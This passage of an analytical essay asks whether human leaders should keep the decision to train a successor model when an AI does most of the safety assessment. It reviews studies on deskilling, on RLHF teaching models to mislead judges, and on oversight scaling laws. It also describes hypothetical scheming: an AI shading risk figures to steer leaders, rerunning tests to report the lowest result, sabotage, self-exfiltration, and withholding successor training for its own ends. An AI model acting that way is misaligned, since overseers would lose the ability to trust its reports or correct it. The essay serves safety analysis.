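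One of those differences may be useful to the developer: pairs did better, even compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and her colleagues call this exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. If it holds, the developer might do better to have people decide how much risk is acceptable and let A calculate the statistics than to have people redo A's calculations. Pairs also improved more on people alone when the AI explained itself, but that could be because people accepted more good advice, without getting better at rejecting bad advice.

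In *AutoAnalysis*, people also handed research labour to AI agents, which searched 15,495 records, chose the 420 papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Even if they had found no mistakes in 30 papers, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. A second AI system from a different model family audited more of the work, but the researchers warn that different families may make similar errors. The developer would have the same difficulty checking an assessment of B, though a mistaken assessment would do more damage than a mistaken average in a meta-analysis, which other researchers can redo.

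### Losing skill through relying on AI

People may also get worse at checking if AI does most of it for them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, using data from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Once the centres had the tool, doctors used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

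Budzyń and colleagues measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were specialists who had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers think that doctors who get used to the AI may become less motivated and focused when it is off.

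This was an observational study, so something else may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start saw the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. However, the later group included more men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often, which should have raised the detection rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may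 lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was no real change from the start once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small loss or gain.

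Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have depended on it.

The developer's reviewers would be more like the Polish doctors, because they would use AI every day and only occasionally have to judge something without it. Both studies measured detection but not false alarms, so they can't show whether a reviewer who relies on AI also becomes more likely to stop safe work. The comparison is also limited because an endoscopist has found thousands of polyps before the AI arrives, while nobody has comparable practice at recognising hidden aims in a powerful model. If A does most of the safety research from early on, the reviewers may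 never develop that skill in the first place, which would make it harder for people to take decisions back after a handover.

### Weaker judges and stronger systems

In the medical experiments, people could have caught many of the AI's mistakes themselves. Some machine-learning experiments are closer to the developer's problem, in which the judge is weaker than the system being reviewed and the system's training depends on what the judge approves.

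Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a reading question or programming problem was correct, then checked those judgements against the right answers. After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

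A false positive here is a wrong answer that a person accepts as right. For a person deciding whether to veto, this is a missed danger rather than a false alarm, so these figures show that detection got worse. Nobody set out to make the models deceptive. The experiment supports the prediction by Bowkis and colleagues that training on human approval will remove only the errors people notice.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, but the experiment closely resembles the running example. The developer's reviewers have 4.8 minutes for each task, which is within the range that Wen and colleagues allowed. The leaders would spend much longer on the scaling decision, and more time might well help them. But they wouldn't have an answer key for whether B is safe, so they couldn't find out, as the researchers did, whether A had become more persuasive without becoming more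 reliable.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games to see what happens as the gap between judge and system widens. They rated the models' general ability in Elo, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points. They fitted curves to the results and used them to estimate how often a chain of oversight, like the one from A to B to C, would succeed. Adding a link makes each gap smaller but creates another place for the chain to fail, so they also calculated the best number of links.

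"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often an overseer succeeds when the system it oversees is rated 400 Elo points higher. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (where players try to identify hidden opponents), 10.0% in a game about backdoors hidden in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower still for stronger systems.

These numbers aren't forecasts for Model B. Each game has rules and a winner, and the stronger player is trying to beat the overseer, so the results are most relevant if A is scheming. An honest A might help its reviewers find mistakes. A single success rate also doesn't show how many failures were missed dangers and how many were false alarms. The results do suggest that the size of each step matters a great deal, and so does the form of oversight, since debate did about four times as well as the next best game. But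 if a company relied on a method with a 51.7% success rate, its oversight would still fail nearly half the time.

Weaker overseers can do much better when they get feedback. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weaker AI overseers restrained a stronger, adversarial agent, and the system adjusted its caution according to how often things went wrong. With the target set at 10%, the rate of bad behaviour was 9.7% on coding tasks and 10.9% in text-based games. The mathematical guarantee depends on the overseers learning after each step how much harm it did, and it covers the long-run average. According to the paper, the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The fictional developer makes one decision about training B, may not find out for months whether it was right, and might not be able to correct it by then.

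## Whether keeping the final decision human lowers the trust required

Suppose the fictional developer lets Model A do nearly everything, including the safety assessment of Model B, but the leaders still decide whether to train B. In a footnote to Redwood Research's post on deference, Greenblatt says that people might do better to keep the highest-level strategic decisions and take advice from AI, but that it isn't clear this makes the requirements for safe deference "notably lower". Those requirements are the AI's alignment, its epistemics (how good it is at forming accurate beliefs) and its elicitation (whether it applies its full ability to the task).

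He doesn't spell out why, but the reasoning probably goes something like this:

1. The leaders rely on a safety assessment to decide whether to train B.
2. A writes the assessment.
3. The leaders and their staff can't check it well enough to find a serious error.
4. So if A wrongly concludes that B is safe, the leaders will very probably train B.
5. So A has to be almost as reliable when the leaders decide as when it decides alone.

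Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to assemble more and more of the assessments, and they expect human judgement of that work to be systematically flawed, which supports steps 2 and 3. They also count steering a whole body of research as hard to supervise, because somebody has to judge whether the research is broad enough. If A also does the steering, it has influenced the decision before it starts writing the assessment.

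Step 3 matters most. Suppose the company will accept at most a 1% chance of training B if B is unsafe. If A decides alone, it can wrongly approve an unsafe model at most 1% of the time. If people catch a share d of A's wrong approvals, that limit rises to 1%/(1 − d). When d is 5%, the limit is 1.05%, so keeping the final decision human barely lowers the trust required. When d is 80%, the limit is 5%, which is much easier to meet.

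Greenblatt's remark therefore seems right for the arrangement he was discussing, in which AI does virtually all the other work, but it is much less convincing for a company whose staff still understand most of the evidence.

### A leader who decides from AI briefings

The argument applies even to leaders who read every page of the assessment, argue about it for a week and sometimes refuse. The commenter on Kokotajlo's draft who proposed the term "epistemic handoff" imagined a similar case, in which a president makes all his own decisions but bases them on briefings and analyses from Agent-4, the AI system in *AI 2027*. To the commenter, this began to feel like decision-handoff in disguise.

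*Types of Handoff to AIs* counts a leader who always agrees with the AIs as having handed over the decisions, but the president in the example doesn't simply agree. A cautious leader could read the briefing, which puts the risk from B at 3%, and refuse, while a bolder one could read it and go ahead. To predict the decision, an outsider would have to know something about the leader as well as about A.

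That difference shrinks if A knows what the leader will accept. Suppose the evidence supports any estimate from 1% to 4%, and the leader's limit is 2%. She will approve B if the briefing says 1.5% and refuse if it says 3%, so whoever picks the figure can make the decision for her without lying. She could ask for the whole range and the reasons for it. That would help if A were merely careless in presenting its findings, but a scheming A could choose the range too.

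Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that people would overrule an AI. He asks whether a judge deciding bail will ever go against an AI system that labels the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system on a familiar question, he thinks people will find it much harder to resist a superhuman AI arguing about an even more capable one. He offers no figures on judges, but the medical experiments, in which readers missed cancers they could find unaided, give his view some support.

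### An honest AI with a different appetite for risk

Keeping the final decision human removes one requirement, because A no longer has to share the leaders' view of how much risk is worth taking. The leaders still need A to report honestly that B carries a 3% risk, but they can then apply their own limit. Similarly, Kokotajlo's nonprofit board could trust a chief executive never to lie and still not want her to set its course. Greenblatt's remark therefore does not imply that the human decision changes nothing.

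But A's own risk tolerance can still affect the report. Suppose A would accept a risk of 5%. After a month, its research shows that the risk from B is below 5%, so it considers the question answered and moves its agents to other work. The leaders, whose limit is 2%, get an honest report that doesn't establish whether the risk is below their limit. They can have A continue the research for another month, but that uses up a sixth of their lead.

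They could prevent this by telling A their limit at the start. An honest A would then keep investigating until it could say whether the risk was above or below 2%, but a scheming A would know that its estimate had to come in below 2%.

The leaders also have to know that A is honest before any of this helps, and A needs good judgement too. With poor judgement, A might sincerely report 1% when a better researcher would have said 10%. So all three of Greenblatt's requirements still apply to the assessment, but the leaders can now use an adviser whose priorities differ from theirs.

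### A veto that can only stop

The leaders can mostly just refuse what A proposes. This limits one kind of error, because B isn't trained until people agree, however strongly A recommends it. But refusing doesn't prevent harm that A could do without asking, such as sabotaging code or copying itself out of the company's computers. And if A never proposes the safest way to build B, the leaders can't approve it.

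A can also propose B again. Suppose the leaders have a 20% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe plan at each review, independent of earlier reviews. After five proposals, the chance that they have approved one is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. They could require new evidence before each new proposal, but A would produce that evidence.

How much a developer loses by refusing depends on its rival. OpenAI said that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Conitzer uses simple game theory to work out when it makes sense to stop alone. He considers two players who each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to both players. If both start, the risks may add up, so that each player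 faces expected damage of 2r. Or both projects may share the same risk. For example, if such projects either always end in disaster or never do, a second project adds no danger.

The table applies his figures for r = 1.5 to the developer's choice about B.

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks add up:** developer trains B | −0.5 | −2 |
| **Risks add up:** developer refuses | 0 | −1.5 |
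| **Shared risk:** developer trains B | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Shared risk:** developer refuses | 0 | −1.5 |

If the risks add up, the developer does better to refuse regardless of what the rival does. If the risk is shared, refusing is better only when the rival also refuses, because once the rival has gone ahead, the developer gives up the benefit without reducing the risk. Conitzer compares the shared-risk case to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. If one tenant is already lighting candles, the other is no safer sitting in the dark. He finds it crazy that anyone would end up in that situation, and thinks the tenants should be able to agree not to light candles.

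If the risks add and r is smaller, at 0.75, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains by going ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off (−0.5 each) than if neither had. He suspects that the way risks really combine lies somewhere between his two assumptions. The fictional developer's position also differs from his game because its rival is six months behind. Refusing would therefore delay the training of a model like B by up to six months, and the value of that delay depends on what people can do in that time.

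### Evidence that doesn't come from A

People may know things about A and B that A didn't tell them, from tests run by outside evaluators or from accidents that happen publicly. In principle, they can then decide without relying on A's assessment, though how far they can do so depends on how strong the outside evidence is.

Suppose the leaders start with a 10% chance that B would be unsafe, and an outside group tests small trial models with its own methods. The tests give a favourable result 90% of the time if B would be safe and 40% of the time if it would be unsafe. An unfavourable result raises the estimated risk to 40%, while a favourable one lowers it only to about 4.7%. Leaders who refuse above 2% would refuse either way, unless A's own assessment brought the estimate down further. The outside tests could therefore give the leaders a reason to stop, but the leaders would still have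 to rely on A to go ahead. The tests could bring the estimate below 2% on their own only if they caught about 84% of the cases in which B would be unsafe, rather than 60%.

The quality of independent evaluation therefore matters a great deal, and companies have begun to give more outsiders access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, mentions OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a US law that would give independent experts the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But even with access, evaluators would still face the 600,000 tasks behind the assessment, and if they use copies of A to read them, their evidence is no longer independent of A.

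Incidents such as the one behind OpenAI's September pause are easier to understand, but they mostly give people reasons to stop. A year without an incident would not help the leaders tell whether A was safe or patiently scheming.

A company can also stop before an accident happens. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Business Standard reports that Amodei said no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted more time to improve security and alignment. According to UA.News, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to teams including safety and monitoring, planned to move more than 100 other employees, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects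 continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

This is a clearer case of people refusing a scaling step in advance than OpenAI's summer pauses. But much of the work concerned security, such as isolated computing clusters and more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities that the company says it has dealt with. Engineers can inspect these themselves, though they would find it harder to judge whether an argument about B's hidden aims was sound.

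### Limits set in advance

The leaders could also make part of the decision early, while they still understand the evidence. They might promise now not to train B if trial models get sabotage past their monitors in more than 10% of attempts. A couldn't talk them out of it later with an argument they couldn't follow.

They would still depend on whoever did the measuring. Suppose the true rate is 12%, so the company ought to stop. In a test of 100 attempts, the chance that ten or fewer succeed and the result looks acceptable is about one in three. If A runs the test three times and reports only the lowest result, that chance rises to about 70%. People can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts beforehand and counting the results themselves, but it is harder to make sure that the test will still measure the right thing when B learns to hide sabotage in a way nobody thought of.

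Some limits take hardly any understanding to check. A waiting period is one, because anyone can check the dates and A can't reinterpret them. In November, Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), a Chinese news report.

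If the developer's reviewers spent the entire wait checking the tasks behind the assessment of B, they could check 11,200 in 14 days, which is less than 2% of the total. In 90 days they could check 72,000, or 12%, but a 90-day wait would use up half of the developer's lead unless the rival had to wait as well.

A cap on the computing power for B's training would be similarly easy to check, since engineers can count chips. But the cap would limit B's capabilities less as A found better training methods. Conitzer points out that a few key improvements of this kind might be enough for an AI to train a system more powerful than itself.

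In an essay published on the same day as Amodei's, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman instead proposed limits tied to capability, restricting how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would need stronger safeguards before crossing each threshold. They worry that even an AI designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people can't understand its decisions. This is close to the right worry, but the proposal requires measuring how far a model exceeds human abilities, and human tests can't measure that once a model gets everything right.

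People may not even agree on the conditions. At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Conitzer joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person dropped out because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. Over two sessions, the others filled a spreadsheet with conditions such as fixing security holes, making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes, and deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with the good of humanity. Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so much because the participants were imagining different outcomes. Some conditions are easy to write down, but the most important ones may depend on an understanding nobody has yet.

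A company can also change its own rules when they become inconvenient. Amodei argues that only law can ensure everyone complies. Law would also help the fictional developer by making its rival stop at the same point. Redwood Research's post describes an ideal world in which developers have plenty of time and need something like a safety case before each increase in capability, but Greenblatt considers this unlikely.

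Of the ways to keep the decision human, limits set in advance probably do the most to reduce what people need from A, as long as people also do the measuring. These limits work best as reasons to stop. The leaders can tell from a calendar that it is too early to use B, but not that B is safe.

### What speaks for letting AI decide

If a human decision adds little safety, it may not be worth its drawbacks. Bentham's Bulldog makes the most ambitious case for giving it up, in an essay he wrote as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He thinks AI could be more virtuous, smarter and faster than people. Developers can train AI to be compassionate and scrupulous, whereas human evolution was not directed at those traits. He would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job, which he thinks it isn't yet.

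He doesn't think having people decide with AI advice would be enough. If AI makes better decisions than people, it will usually be right when they disagree, so a human veto would mostly block good decisions. He compares this to letting a beginner veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. He also expects people to ignore the advice they most need. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it, and he thinks they would treat an AI's unwelcome moral conclusions the same way.

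The chess comparison doesn't apply well to B. Carlsen and the beginner on his side both want to win and agree on what winning is. If A and the leaders disagree about whether to accept a 3% risk of catastrophe for faster medical progress, A's greater skill doesn't make its preference right. A chess player also has to make some move, whereas the developer can wait another month to train B. The analogy does work for factual questions. If A says an experiment is flawed and the leaders disagree, they should probably believe A, provided they have good reason to think it's honest.

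Speed is a stronger reason to let AI decide. A week's delay does little harm if the company is deciding when to start a training run, but a lot if the rival's systems are attacking its network. That suggests handing over urgent defensive decisions well before the decision about B, which develops over months. The evidence for better judgement is also narrow so far, because the agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* worked only on problems that people had chosen and could score, and nobody has a comparable score for scaling decisions.

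AI might also make possible some agreements that people can't reach. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems may negotiate better than people and that the other side may trust them more, for instance because it can inspect their "source code". A commenter replied that this idea belongs to an earlier period of AI. Developers train current models instead of writing them line by line, and the models can't interpret their own weights any more than people can read their own neurons. Two companies could still test a model together, but its behaviour would be weaker evidence than a direct reading of its intentions.

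Even then, the developer and its rival wouldn't need to let the model decide when to scale. They could agree on a limit themselves and let a jointly tested AI monitor both data centres, with the power only to halt runs that broke the agreement. The companies would be placing serious trust in that AI to enforce the limit, but people would have chosen the limit.

### What speaks for keeping people in charge

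People have values at stake in the decision about B, and those values can differ from A's even if A is honest. This reason for keeping the decision human is strongest while people can still understand their options. Conitzer imagines an AI so far beyond us that asking for our views would be like asking a dog, which can usefully express a preference about dinner, whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The leaders deciding about B can still understand a 3% risk of catastrophe and a six-month lead, even if they can't follow the research behind the 3%.

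Legitimacy is harder for a company to claim. If B goes wrong, it may harm people who never agreed to the experiment and can't dismiss the leaders. Saying that a human decided is then a rather weak defence, because that human was an executive with a commercial interest in approving it. Amodei's proposals would partly address this by letting a regulator ban the release of a model it found too dangerous. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* commits the company to human control and to spreading power widely. These aims are separate, because a small group that controls obedient AI could keep full human control while concentrating power. It would no longer need the cooperation of hundreds of employees, any of whom might have refused or told the press.

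Bentham's Bulldog takes the danger of power grabs seriously. He suggests an international project to build the AI systems that will make the big decisions, or a rule that leading models from several companies must all agree on a plan before governments hand over power. Investigators would check that the models weren't colluding. The second idea would protect people against one company's private agenda, but less so against errors that all the models shared because they had learned from similar data.

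#### Would people lose their say?

An obvious objection to his view is that it disenfranchises people. He answers that he expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital minds, and that people may ignore their interests entirely. If so, human control would exclude far more beings than it included. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, though he warns readers not to take the number too literally. He also proposes a compromise in which people keep the solar system and AI decides what to do with the rest of the universe. Finally, he thinks democracy may be valuable mainly for the decisions it produces. We already elect representatives instead of voting on everything, and few people object that children can't vote.

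The argument about digital minds is much weaker if such minds lack experiences that matter morally, or if AI is no more likely than people to take those experiences into account. The compromise may be a reasonable way to divide distant galaxies, but it can't settle who decides about B, because a catastrophe caused by B would happen on Earth. Voters can remove representatives at the next election. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that an early handover should be reversible, with a legal process for people to take back control.

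He also says his essay is mainly about whether to hand over, and much less about when. Before handing over, he would want strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and a record of good decisions with lower stakes, such as running a company. A developer with a new model and a six-month lead probably wouldn't have all of that. So someone could accept his whole argument about the far future and still want people to decide about B.

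#### Which choice is easier to undo

Bentham's Bulldog denies that human control is more reversible, since people have also kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. That is true historically, but leaders who keep the decision about B can hand the next one to A whenever they like. If they hand it over and regret it, they can take it back only if A agrees or they can still force it to. Similarly, if the company decides not to train B today, it can still do so next month, but if it goes ahead, it may be unable to undo the harm.

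*three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that human decision-makers may have another advantage, because a person is hard to simulate, while a thief who copies a model's weights can simulate the model. If the rival stole A's weights, it could try thousands of arguments on its copy until one persuaded the copy to approve a reckless plan, then present that argument to the real A.

### Trust too early, decisions too late

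The AI Futures Project expects most of the powerful people in charge of AI programmes to hand over trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop long after the human mostly slows things down. In between there could be a "worst of both worlds" period. Superhuman AI systems would effectively control their own data centres and have permission to improve themselves, so they could take over if they wanted to. Meanwhile, the world would be full of problems and dangers that these systems could handle much better and faster if people put them in charge.

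The fictional developer could accept most of the danger of relying on A, and lose much of the benefit, without making any single bad decision. It might let A run the computing cluster and write the code that will train B, because that saves time and seems like research. Its leaders might also insist on approving every security repair, which takes them two weeks.

The two halves of the prediction need different remedies. If the company trusts A too early, it should restrict what A can do until it has better evidence. Letting A make more decisions wouldn't fix that. The project isn't confident that the intermediate period would be a mistake, because an AI can be trustworthy without values that people would want to put in charge. In the running example, it seems sensible for people to give up the approvals that A's speed makes useless and keep the decision about B, even if that looks inconsistent.

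### Handing decisions back

Development might slow down after a handover, although people usually assume it would speed up. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems with human values would be frightened by the pace of progress, perhaps within a couple of weeks of taking charge, and would be better than people at arranging a slowdown. It also allows that development could become far faster.

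An AI that doesn't share human values might also slow AI development. One commenter responding to *on the adolescence of technology* argues that an AI robustly smarter than people would see the danger of building something much smarter than itself. It would pause full recursive self-improvement unless it could solve alignment in a way that didn't leave it permanently powerless. So if an AI refused to train its successor, the leaders couldn't conclude that it was on their side, because it might simply fear that the successor wouldn't share its aims. However, a misaligned AI might instead need to advance quickly to overpower people before they found out.

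AI systems might also return the decisions to people altogether, and the same post gives several reasons why they might.

- They might conclude that the handover was a mistake by human standards, for instance because too few people had agreed to it or because the outside dangers were smaller than everyone thought.
- They might have finished a limited job, such as dealing with a hostile AI, and stop before the next phase.
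- They might need to become more capable to go further and be unable to make themselves trustworthy at that level.
- They might discover that they were misaligned, or that bad values were spreading among them, and still be honest enough to give up control.

Suppose Model A trains Model B, B trains Model C, and C reports that it can't vouch for Model D. The decision about whether to scale further would then return to people when they understood the models least, and after C, a much better researcher than they are, had failed to establish that D could be trusted. Their one good option would be to leave D untrained, if competition from a rival developer allowed it.

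A commenter on the post warned that keeping human institutions in place so that people can take back control probably isn't enough, because the institutions can continue to exist formally while losing the competence to do it. After a handover, people would still answer the AI systems' questions and tell them about human values. But reviewing somebody else's plan doesn't exercise the ability to come up with one, make the decision under pressure and carry it through. People can judge difficult work largely because they have done similar work. AI also tends to take over the most expensive decisions first, which are the ones that built people's judgement.

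The commenter thinks nobody would notice the reviewers losing the ability to do the work, because their reviews could go on sounding competent for years afterwards. The better the AI performed, the harder it would be to justify paying people to practise. The colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence on how quickly skills fade. The fictional company's leaders would start with far less practice than the doctors in those studies, since they may have made only two or three scaling decisions. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only about half of those who took part in the last human decision will still be there three years later.

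The commenter doesn't say what it would take to maintain these skills. A small team could make its own assessment and decision about each new model before seeing A's, and record where the two disagree. Redwood Research suggests something similar for the period around a handover, with people and AI systems working in parallel so that the company can judge whether deference is worthwhile. The small team would probably be slower than A and often wrong, and the company would have to keep paying for it through years when A's decisions appeared to be going well.
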